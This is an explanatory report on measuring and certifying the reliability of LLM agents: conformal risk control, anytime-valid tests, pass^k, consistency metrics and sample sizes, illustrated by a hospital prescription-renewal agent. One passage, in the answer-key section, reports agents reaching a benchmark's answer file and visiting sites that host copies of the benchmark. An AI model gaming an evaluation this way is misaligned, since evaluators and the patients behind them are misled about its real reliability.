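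All of these methods need runs with known outcomes, and a reliable agent produces few failures to learn from. If 2% of renewals go wrong, 500 labelled runs contain about ten failures, and collecting 100 failures takes about 5,000 runs. The labels also have to capture the faults that matter. If a reviewer checks only that the dose fits the recorded kidney value, they will mark the metformin run as a success, and the estimator will learn to assign high confidence to runs like it.

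HTC requires token probabilities and a finished run, so the hospital would have to hold each order until the score is ready. If the hospital later adds riskier drugs, the transfer results suggest that HTC may still rank runs well, but its probabilities may become inaccurate. Like the entropy-based scores, HTC would probably miss the stale test.

A probe requires access to the model's activations, so the hospital or its supplier has to run the model itself. A new model's activations have different meanings, so someone has to refit the probe each time the model is replaced. A probe could in principle catch the stale test, since the model has read the date, but its training data would have to include runs in which that mistake occurred and a reviewer labelled it as a failure.

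Retraining the agent is the most demanding option. Hathidara's live training used 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts each, or 2,880 runs, which no hospital could carry out on real patients. Training a hospital agent this way would need a simulated hospital whose records go out of date as often as real ones do. If every kidney value in the simulation is recent, training won't teach the agent to lower its confidence when a value is old.

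## Statistical guarantees: bounding the rate of wrong decisions

Even with a well-trained estimator, the hospital has to decide how low the estimated risk must be before a renewal can go out without a pharmacist. Conformal risk control, a statistical method from 2024, uses past runs to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of wrong acceptances below a stated limit on average. It works with any of the scores described so far, even if the score isn't calibrated.

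### Choosing the threshold

The hospital first collects a set of runs, and pharmacists label each one as a success or a failure. Each run also gets a risk score, such as one minus its confidence. The rule accepts runs that score at or below the threshold and passes the others to a pharmacist. A failed run that the rule accepts has a loss of 1. All other runs have a loss of 0, including failed runs that go to a pharmacist.

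Raising the threshold can only add accepted failures. The method picks the highest threshold at which

(1 + accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled runs and α is the limit. With 199 runs and a limit of 5%, the left side is (1 + accepted failures)/200, so at most 9 runs may be both accepted and wrong. In practice, someone sorts the runs from lowest to highest risk, counts the failures, and sets the threshold just below the tenth.

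The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next run, whose outcome is still unknown. Even if that run is an accepted failure, at most 10 of the 200 runs are accepted failures. If the next run is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being an accepted failure is at most 5%.

That "if" is the method's main assumption, called exchangeability. It means that the order of the runs carries no information, so the next run is like a random draw from the same pile. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the method to agents by treating each whole run as one observation. The steps inside a run can then depend on each other in any way, which avoids the problem that made the product of step confidences unreliable.

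The guarantee holds even for a useless score. Suppose 24 of the 199 runs failed. If the risk scores were random numbers, the tenth failure would come at around the eightieth run, and the rule would accept about 79 runs. With a good score, the rule might accept 170, leaving the pharmacists 29 runs to check instead of about 120. If only 9 of the runs had failed, the rule would accept all 199, however good or bad the score was.

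### Errors among all runs and among accepted runs

The 5% limit applies to wrong acceptances as a share of all runs, including those that a pharmacist handles. The error rate among accepted runs alone can be much higher. In the example, it is 9/170 (5.3%) with the good score and 9/79 (11.4%) with the random one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give a more extreme example, in which a system accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of those 10 wrong. Its wrong acceptances are 2% of all questions but 20% of the accepted ones.

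A patient whose renewal went out unchecked would presumably care about the rate among accepted runs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies guarantees for that rate. The simplest version takes the observed error rate among the m accepted cases and adds a safety margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)),

where δ is the tolerated chance that the guarantee is false. With δ = 10% and 150 accepted runs, the margin is 10 percentage points, so the hospital could not certify a 5% limit even if all 150 were correct. It would need 600 accepted runs without an error. Other formulas have smaller margins. Kotte compared three of them on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using single outputs such as extracted names and answers to questions. At strict limits, the simplest formula certified 51 combinations and the best one 80.

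Kotte also calculates the minimum share of cases that any method must refuse. If a share μ of all cases is wrong and at most a share α of accepted cases may be wrong, this minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). For an agent that fails on 12% of renewals and a limit of 5%, it is 0.07/0.95, or 7.4%. Reaching it requires a perfect score, one that sends only failures to the pharmacist. The hospital needs only an estimate of the failure rate to calculate the minimum, so it can do this before building anything.

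### The luck of one calibration set

Conformal risk control limits the average rate of wrong decisions over all the sets of 199 runs the hospital might have collected. The hospital has only one set, which may by chance produce a threshold that is too lenient. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 calibration cases and a 10% limit, there is a 48% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. For the renewal agent, with 199 runs and a 5% limit, the chance is about 46%. The excess is usually small, but for roughly one set in ten the true rate would be above 7%.

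Hultberg and colleagues add a safety margin for this, which also covers the case where a hospital keeps adding labelled runs and resetting its threshold. Each reset could produce a bad threshold, so a margin large enough for a single calibration is too small for a long series. With a chosen probability, their margin keeps the true rate below the limit at every size of the calibration set. The table applies their formula to a 5% limit and a 90% probability.

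| Labelled runs | Accepted failures allowed, average guarantee | Accepted failures allowed, 90% confidence at every size |
|---|---|---|
| 199 | 9 | 1 |
| 500 | 24 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 99 | 65 |

With 199 runs, the stronger guarantee makes the rule much stricter, because it must stop just below the second failure instead of the tenth. With 2,000 runs, the difference is much smaller. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that if the margin shrinks appreciably faster than theirs as data accumulate, the true rate is certain to exceed the limit at some point. The method kept to the limit in tests on simulated data and image labelling, but they did not test it on agents.

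### Limits for each step

A hospital might prefer to set a limit on the failure rate of each step, especially if different suppliers provide the record reader, the interaction checker and the dose calculator. The sum of these limits is a limit for the whole run. If each of five steps fails in at most 1% of runs, then 1,000 runs contain at most 50 step failures on average, so at most 50 runs, or 5%, contain a failure. The rate reaches 5% only if no run contains two failures. The bound holds whether or not the steps fail independently.

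Dividing a limit on the whole run among its steps requires more labelled runs. To keep the total at 1%, each of the five steps gets 0.2%, and by the conformal formula a 0.2% limit requires at least 499 labelled runs before the rule can accept anything. A single 1% limit applied to the whole run requires at least 99.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how loose the sum of the per-stage limits is as a bound on failed runs. The agent classifies network traffic and then names the attack variant. At each stage it produces a set of labels that should contain the true one, and a run fails if either set misses it. Li set a 5% limit on misses at each stage, for a total of 10%, and tested six open models on two datasets. On average, 7.3% of runs failed. One of the twelve model-dataset combinations slightly exceeded the total, at 10.6%,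 which the guarantee permits because it covers only the average over calibration sets.

Auditing complete runs gave a tighter limit. Li counted the runs that failed at either stage and calculated an upper confidence bound on that share for the system actually in use. With 3,500 audited runs on one dataset and 1,376 on the other, the bound averaged 8.6%. Auditing the stages separately and then correcting for the overlap of their failures gave 9.9%, hardly better than the simple sum. The audit also has to be large enough to help. With 397 and 109 runs, the bound on complete runs was 12.4%, worse than the 10% available without any audit.

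The experiments covered only two stages, so they don't show how much a direct audit would help with five. An audit of the whole run can also catch failures like the stale kidney test, where every step may pass its own check.

When only one stage makes the final decision, the stages' error budgets add up to the exact total rather than an upper bound. Sun and colleagues studied a cascade of this kind, in which a cheap model answers first and passes doubtful questions to stronger ones. Each question is accepted at most once, so the total number of wrong acceptances is the sum across stages, and an operator can see which model uses up the budget. But the main comparison used a limit of 45%, which is far too loose for prescriptions.

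### ToolChain-CRC and changing tools

ToolChain-CRC is designed for agents that search documents and call tools. It gives each step a risk score S based on signals such as weak search results or a tool error, and combines them into a score for the run:

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − Sₜ).

A renewal with four steps at 0.05 and one at 0.40 scores 0.51. This score also comes from the product rule, but the rule's flaws matter less here because the method uses the score only to rank runs and sets the threshold from the labelled runs.

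A run counts as failed if an audit finds a failure at any step, even if the final answer looks fine. Opoku and Banahene point out that a rule calibrated on visible errors in the final answer puts no limit on how often these earlier failures happen. The stale kidney test is one such failure, and it would count under the run-level rule only if the auditors check the test's date.

Exchangeability no longer holds when search systems, tools or requests change. ToolChain-CRC then gives more weight to old runs that resemble the current ones. It also reports the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each run. If 10 of the 199 runs share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 10, and the threshold is based on very little evidence.

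Most of the experiments were simulations or scripted question answering with passages from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset. In the most realistic one, a scripted agent retrieved a passage, sometimes used a counting tool, checked whether the passage supported the answer, then answered or passed the question on. Halfway through, the tasks got harder: more passages were misleading, and the agent used the tool more often. The limit for wrong acceptances was 8% of all runs. After the change, the rate was 35.5% for a rule based on the final answer, 22.9% for a fixed threshold on the whole run, and 5.5% for ToolChain-CRC.

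ToolChain-CRC stayed within the limit mainly by declining to accept 86.4% of the runs. It accepted the other 13.6%, and about 40% of those were wrong, since wrong acceptances made up 5.5% of all runs. The test was deliberately severe, with retrieval failing in 91% of the runs after the change. Still, a hospital that looked only at the 5.5% would greatly underestimate the share of issued renewals that were wrong.

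The theory offers little protection when conditions change. Opoku and Banahene prove a limit on the rate of wrong acceptances for this case, but it includes an allowance that grows as current runs differ more from the old ones and as the effective sample size shrinks. In a simulated test, the median estimate of this allowance was 67.5 percentage points, on top of a limit of 8%. The observed rate of wrong acceptances was only 0.3%, because the rule declined to accept 97.7% of the runs. In most of the other experiments, the fixed threshold on the whole run did nearly as well as the weighted version, so the larger benefit seems to come from scoring the whole run. No experiment used a language model, and Opoku and Banahene call for tests on agents in production.

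### Tests that run during deployment

A threshold chosen in January won't show whether the agent has become worse by March. The hospital could check the error rate every week, but with an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. Another kind of test keeps that chance below a set limit no matter how often the hospital checks.

It works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the agent is exceeding its error limit. For a limit of 5%, each accepted renewal that turns out wrong multiplies the money by 2.9, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.9. If the true error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5%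 chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment.

Four errors among the first fourteen renewals are enough to trigger the alarm, since 2.9⁴ × 0.9¹⁰ is about 25. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 30 renewals on average, and at 10% it takes roughly 300. The test reacts slowly after a long run of correct renewals. After 100 in a row, the gambler has 0.00003 units left and would need 13 consecutive errors to reach 20. Restarting the test at set times solves this, but the 5% chance of a false alarm has to be split among the restarts.

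ToolChain-CRC includes an alarm of this type, in which the evidence grows with observed failures. Opoku and Banahene suggest checking it after every search or tool call. That works only if someone can tell by then whether the step has failed, and a hospital often can't. *E-valuator* (2025) avoids this problem by testing the scores a verifier gives during a run. It uses past runs to learn how these scores tend to develop when an agent succeeds and when it fails. After each step, the test updates the evidence on whether the current run looks more like a success or a failure, while limiting the rate of false alarms. The test can't work if the verifier's scores look the same in successful and failed runs.

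*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reverses the bet. It starts from the assumption that releasing outputs is unsafe and releases nothing until correct outputs have built up enough evidence to the contrary. It tests each candidate threshold separately and uses the most permissive one that has passed. With a 5% limit and the largest bet the method allows, a correct output raises the evidence by 2.6% and an error halves it. If there are 15 thresholds and the overall error allowance is 10%, the evidence for each threshold must reach 300. That takes about 220 correct outputs if there are no errors, and each error adds another 27 to the number needed.

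One of their examples is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its medical chatbot releases to fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. They tested the method on recorded answers from eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and other fields. Its error rate among released answers never exceeded the limit in 480 repeated streams. Ordinary conformal risk control didn't exceed the limit either, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit. In the main comparison, the new method released between 29% and 72% of the answers, depending on the benchmark, but the limit was 20% or more on six of the eight benchmarks. The tests covered single answers, not agent runs.

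The mathematical guarantee is a little weaker than these results because it allows the error rate to exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks as the method releases more outputs. When Khosravi and Huo rearranged the answers to imitate sudden changes, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 160 streams, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 scenarios.

### New models, late outcomes and rare harms

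A new version of the agent's model changes both the risk scores and the failures, so the old labelled runs no longer represent future runs. The hospital could replay old requests with the new model in a safe copy of its systems and have pharmacists label the results. This is harder if the agent talks to patients, because nobody knows how they would have answered a question that the old version never asked. A change to a tool also makes the old runs unrepresentative, for instance if the laboratory starts reporting kidney values in a different unit.

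Thresholds can fail completely after such changes. Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit. Fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 of them, and so did a method that keeps adjusting its threshold. A running test correctly certified none of the 16. In Li's study, classifiers calibrated on one network's traffic missed the true label in every case on the other network's traffic, even though one of the models still ranked the right label first 78% of the time. The old threshold required near-certainty, and almost no label reached it on the unfamiliar traffic. Nearly all the sets of labels were therefore empty, which made the failure visible, and an agent could pass every case with an empty set to a person.

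Khosravi and Huo allow regular updates to the model, as long as the score for each output is fixed before anyone checks it. They also assume that a threshold stays safe once it has passed its test. If that is doubtful, they recommend restarting the tests every 1,000 to 2,000 outputs. After each restart, the method needs about 100 to 400 outputs before it can release anything again. Hultberg and colleagues leave model updates to future work. Their version for changed conditions requires the hospital to know exactly how much more or less common each kind of case has become, and hospitals will rarely know this.

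Running tests also depend on timely outcomes. Harm from too much metformin may take weeks to appear. If the hospital renews 20 prescriptions a day and learns the outcomes after 90 days, 1,800 renewals will have gone out before the first result arrives. The test remains valid, but any alarm comes too late for those patients. A pharmacist could check renewals the same day, but would find only the errors that a pharmacist would notice.

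Checking every run would defeat the purpose of the agent, so the hospital will probably check a sample. Khosravi and Huo show that their guarantee still holds if the outputs to check are chosen at random and each checked output counts for more. If staff check one in five, each result counts five times, and the proven limit on the average time to certify a threshold becomes five times as long. The calculation doesn't cover outcomes that aren't missing at random. If the hospital hears only from patients who complain, or loses track of patients who fall ill and go elsewhere, the observed error rate could be too high or too low.

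Rare, severe harms are the hardest to limit this way. If every loss is 0 or 1, a misfiled note counts as much as a tenfold overdose. Conformal risk control also allows graded losses, such as 1 for an overdose and 0.1 for the note, but the average loss could still be low despite a few overdoses. The hospital could instead set a separate limit for overdoses, say 1 in 10,000. By the formula, the rule could then accept no runs until the hospital had labelled 9,999, and even then it could accept only those ranked below the first overdose. A fixed maximum dose in the ordering software would be more practical than a statistical threshold.

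### What the average means for one patient

Suppose 95% of patients have complete and recent records, and the agent fails on 1% of them. The other 5% have outdated kidney tests, and the agent fails on 80% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80%, or 4.95%. A hospital with a 5% limit could accept every run and stay within that limit, even though most patients with outdated tests would get the wrong dose.

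Setting a separate limit for each group is a partial remedy. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) does this for the parts of a tool call. In a prescription order, for instance, the drug, the dose and the receiving pharmacy could each have their own threshold and limit, so that many harmless fields can't hide errors in the dose. The method applies the same formula within each group and puts groups that can't be certified alone into a shared high-risk group.

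The hospital could likewise set a limit for patients with outdated tests, if it knows that this group needs one. A 5% limit would require at least 19 labelled runs from the group, which means labelling about 380 runs overall, since the group makes up 5% of patients. With just 19 runs from the group, the rule could accept only runs that scored below the group's lowest-scoring failure. At a failure rate of 80%, it would probably accept almost none.

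## Repeated-run tests: how consistently an agent succeeds

Suppose the renewal agent completes 90 of 100 test renewals, with one run for each patient. Perhaps the other ten patients have records that the agent can't handle. The hospital could then look for what those records have in common and send similar requests to a pharmacist. Or perhaps the agent fails one time in ten whoever the patient is, so there is no pattern to find. A success rate from one run per task fits both explanations, so it is of little use in predicting the next decision. Telling them apart requires running the same tasks several times. Earlier, agreement between reruns served as a confidence score for one run, but here the reruns measure how consistently the agent succeeds.

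### At least once or every time

Two opposite measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, its pass@8 is above 99.99% and its pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight patches and keep one that passes the tests. A hospital that sends out the first order the agent writes needs every run to succeed, so pass^k is the more relevant measure there. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that an agent can produce, but not consistently.

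Pass^k is hard to estimate from a few runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 sets of eight runs is free of failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The estimate is correct on average, since nine successes would give 20% and ten would give 100%, but ten runs are too few for a single estimate to be reliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 17% in this example. That method overestimates pass^k on average. With ten runs and a true success rate of 80%, its average estimate of pass^8 is 29%, compared with a true value of 17%.

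### Two ways to average 50%

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure called outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always completes half its tasks and never completes the other half scores 1. If every task is a coin flip, the score is 0. Both agents succeed 50% of the time, but average pass^8 is 50% for one and 0.4% for the other.

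With few runs per task, the measured score tends to be too high. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2 because five results can't split evenly. With K runs, a task's expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the chance of success. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low. It gave zero to every task with mixed results, even one that succeeded four times out of five, according to the researchers' results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

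An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists an outcome consistency of 0.76 for that model on customer-service tasks, though it completed only 20.5% of them. Readers therefore need the success rate to interpret the score.

Agents differ widely in how their failures are spread across tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a desktop computer. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated coding scenarios with GLM-5.1, chosen as a mid-range model. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) covers a small coding agent.

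| Agent | Tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Mixed results | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Small coding agent | 128 | 8 | 10 | 35 | 83 |

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 87.2%. If that were its chance on every task, it would complete all five runs of a task only 50% of the time. But it did so on 84% of the tasks, and its outcome consistency works out to 0.97. Its success depends mostly on the task, whereas GLM-5.1 could either succeed or fail from run to run on half the scenarios. Five successes don't prove that an agent will always complete a task, because an agent with a 90% chance of success would still pass five times in a row 59% of the time.

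Repeated runs also matter when a hospital compares two agents by their averages. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between single runs of the benchmark. According to a power analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

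### Twelve measures of reliability

A renewal agent could give the same result ten times and still fail when a patient words the request differently. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability, which they drew from engineering practice in fields like aviation and nuclear power. The other three are robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. They measure the four dimensions with twelve metrics, all scaled so that 1 is best.

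| Dimension | Metric | How the researchers compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of edits needed to turn one run's action sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
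| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with injected faults, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Changed formats | Success rate with altered data and tool formats, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | Success rate with paraphrased requests, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus ECE |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
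| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in runs that have one |

The three robustness ratios can't exceed 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under altered conditions.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in how the models generate text, leaving variation from sources such as rounding and server load. They note that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be with randomness on. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

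For the rewording test, GPT-4o produced five versions of each request in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. On τ-bench, the simulated customer used the same style throughout the conversation. At least one published paraphrase makes the task easier, although the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning exactly. It replaces a request for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands with a request for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

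The format test changed how information looked but not what it meant. A flight database might return "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a laboratory system that renames its kidney-function field after an update.

In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a problem such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the test software then makes up to three retries, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls.

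The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters, and treat it as a separate hard constraint. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes catastrophic harm in 1% of runs. Its safety score, which is one minus the chance of a violation times its severity, would be 0.99. Including that score would raise the average from 0.80 to about 0.85, making the agent look more reliable even though its safety is unacceptable.

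### Small gains over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates climbed steadily over 24 months of model development, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. In Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although the newest models completed noticeably more tasks.

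Part of the contrast comes from how the reliability score works. On Princeton's tracker, the least reliable agent completes 17% of tasks and the most reliable completes 75%, but their reliability scores are much closer, at 0.69 and 0.87. The weaker agent scores 0.92 for robustness, compared with 0.94 for the stronger one, and 0.72 for consistency, partly because it fails so regularly. Most of the difference is in predictability, at 0.43 and 0.84. A score that starts so high can't rise as fast as a success rate, so the lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence of a problem than the difference in slope.

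Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for this, but higher success rates would improve calibration even if the models' stated confidence never changed. An agent that always states 90% confidence is off by 40 points if it succeeds half the time and by 10 points if it succeeds 80% of the time. Higher success rates can't be the whole explanation, because the most accurate agent on the tracker isn't the best calibrated.

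Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some recent models it got worse. The agent with the highest success rate on the tracker, 80%, has an AUROC of only 0.54. Even on τ-bench, confidence was of little use for selective prediction. For most models, keeping only the most confident runs gave no better success rate than keeping a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

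Most agents handled the tool faults and changed formats well, though the result for faults is unsurprising if so few errors reached the agents. Rewording caused more trouble, and its effect varied widely between models. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions leaves less room for misunderstanding, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run a different web search. Prescription renewal is closer to τ-bench in this respect, unless the patient mentions something the standard procedure doesn't cover.

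The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Whether the order matters depends on the task. The renewal agent can vary the order of its checks, but it mustn't send the prescription before finishing them. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Consistency also depends on the setting. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 an overall consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

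### When the answer key is wrong

The original τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but earlier work found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Success rates were substantially higher on these tasks than on the full set, and measured calibration and safety were better for almost all agents. An error in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident, because the agent is marked wrong on a task it solved and was confident about.

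Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent that behaves correctly in all five runs can fail all five due to a wrong answer key and still score 1 for consistency. For example, a hospital's answer key for the metformin patient could wrongly list the dose that fits the old kidney value. An agent that stops to order a new test would then fail every time.

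Errors can also favor the agent. While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton researchers found that their GAIA setup left the correct answers in a file the agent could open. They also found many cases of agents visiting websites that host copies of the benchmark. They removed the answers and blocked common copies. An agent that looks up the answer on every run would have perfect outcome consistency, so repeating a test doesn't reveal this problem unless someone reads the records of the runs.

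### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents are far from good enough on realistic tasks to make reliability measures redundant. They accept that a perfect agent wouldn't need these measures, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always stating 100%. But two imperfect agents with the same success rate can differ greatly. If an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks, its developers can study those tasks and its users can avoid them, which isn't possible if the failures change from run to run.

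The objection has some mathematical support even below 100%. An agent with an average success rate a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because the average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average. This minimum is 0.36 at a success rate of 80%, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in the Princeton study, was far above its minimum on the desktop tasks. Inconsistency may therefore be becoming less of a problem for the strongest agents, at least when the wording and tools stay the same.

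But a high success rate doesn't necessarily raise the other measures. An agent that completes 99% of renewals could still have an AUROC of 0.5. It could also succeed far less often when the same requests are reworded.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Models are also inconsistent on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when each had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

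The same five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so they could solve each one but didn't always do so. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Some drop is inevitable when a test requires several successes. If each try has a 97% chance of success, four independent tries will all succeed only 89% of the time.

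Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The 86% therefore isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. The questions also require a single answer and no tools, which isolates the model but leaves out an agent's chances to make or correct mistakes over many steps. The most relevant result for the renewal agent may be that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. If another clinic sends the kidney value as a scanned page, the agent might read it correctly one day and misread it the next.

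### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs N large enough that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

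A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After N runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Small tests prove very little by this standard. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) reports that after ten runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

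A good agent can also fail the test. One that fails only once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 runs. If the hospital decides in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4,740 runs. At five minutes per run, a pharmacist would need about 250 hours to check 2,995 runs. A hospital that renews 20 prescriptions a day should still expect about seven failures a year if the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, the highest rate allowed.

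The runs must also be independent, so the hospital can't simply run 30 test patients 100 times each. If the agent almost always gives the same result for the same patient, as GPT-6 Astra did on its tasks, those 3,000 runs provide little more information about the overall failure rate than one run per patient. Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Repeating a request shows how much the agent varies on that patient, but setting an upper limit on the failure rate across all patients requires testing many different patients.

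Those patients should be a random sample of the ones the agent will serve. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions. Tidy, invented records would make the agent look more reliable than it is. Known difficult cases would expose faults faster but wouldn't show how often the agent fails in everyday use.

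*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that using past pharmacist-approved renewals as test runs measures the failure rate under review, which may differ from the rate without a reviewer. If the pharmacist corrected doses before approving them and didn't note the changes, the record could look clean even though the agent had made mistakes.

### Conditions outside the test

Even 3,000 runs without a failure are evidence only about the conditions in which they took place. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that guarantees based on such runs depend on assumptions about how test results transfer to real use, and that the tests don't check those assumptions. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet state those conditions fully for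 an agent that may meet any web page, tool or instruction. They offer their metrics as a practical start, not a replacement for that definition.

The hospital can at least estimate the chance that the next renewal will bring a kind of failure it hasn't seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 20 kinds of fault have each appeared once in 1,000 renewals, the chance is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that stays valid however often the tester checks it. In the records of agent sessions used to test the limit, failures fell into 538 categories, and the chance of meeting a new one declined only slowly, from about 15% to just under 10%. The limit helps a hospital decide when to stop testing, but the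 estimate assumes that future requests resemble those in the test.

Changes to the system can suddenly make that assumption false. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of operating conditions and documented evidence. They also argue that the evidence expires when the model, the data or the tools change, and recommend retesting the affected parts after each change. If a hospital's supplier updates the model every few months, a test of 3,000 runs could take up much of the time before the next update.

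The agent in the metformin case would pass most of the repeated tests in this section. It would read the same old kidney value and order the same wrong dose every time, which gives a perfect consistency score. Rewording the request, interrupting the database or renaming the kidney field wouldn't change the date of the kidney test. To find this fault, the hospital would have to make the kidney test older in otherwise identical records and see whether the agent changes its behavior, as a good agent should. The robustness tests instead reward an agent whose results stay the same.

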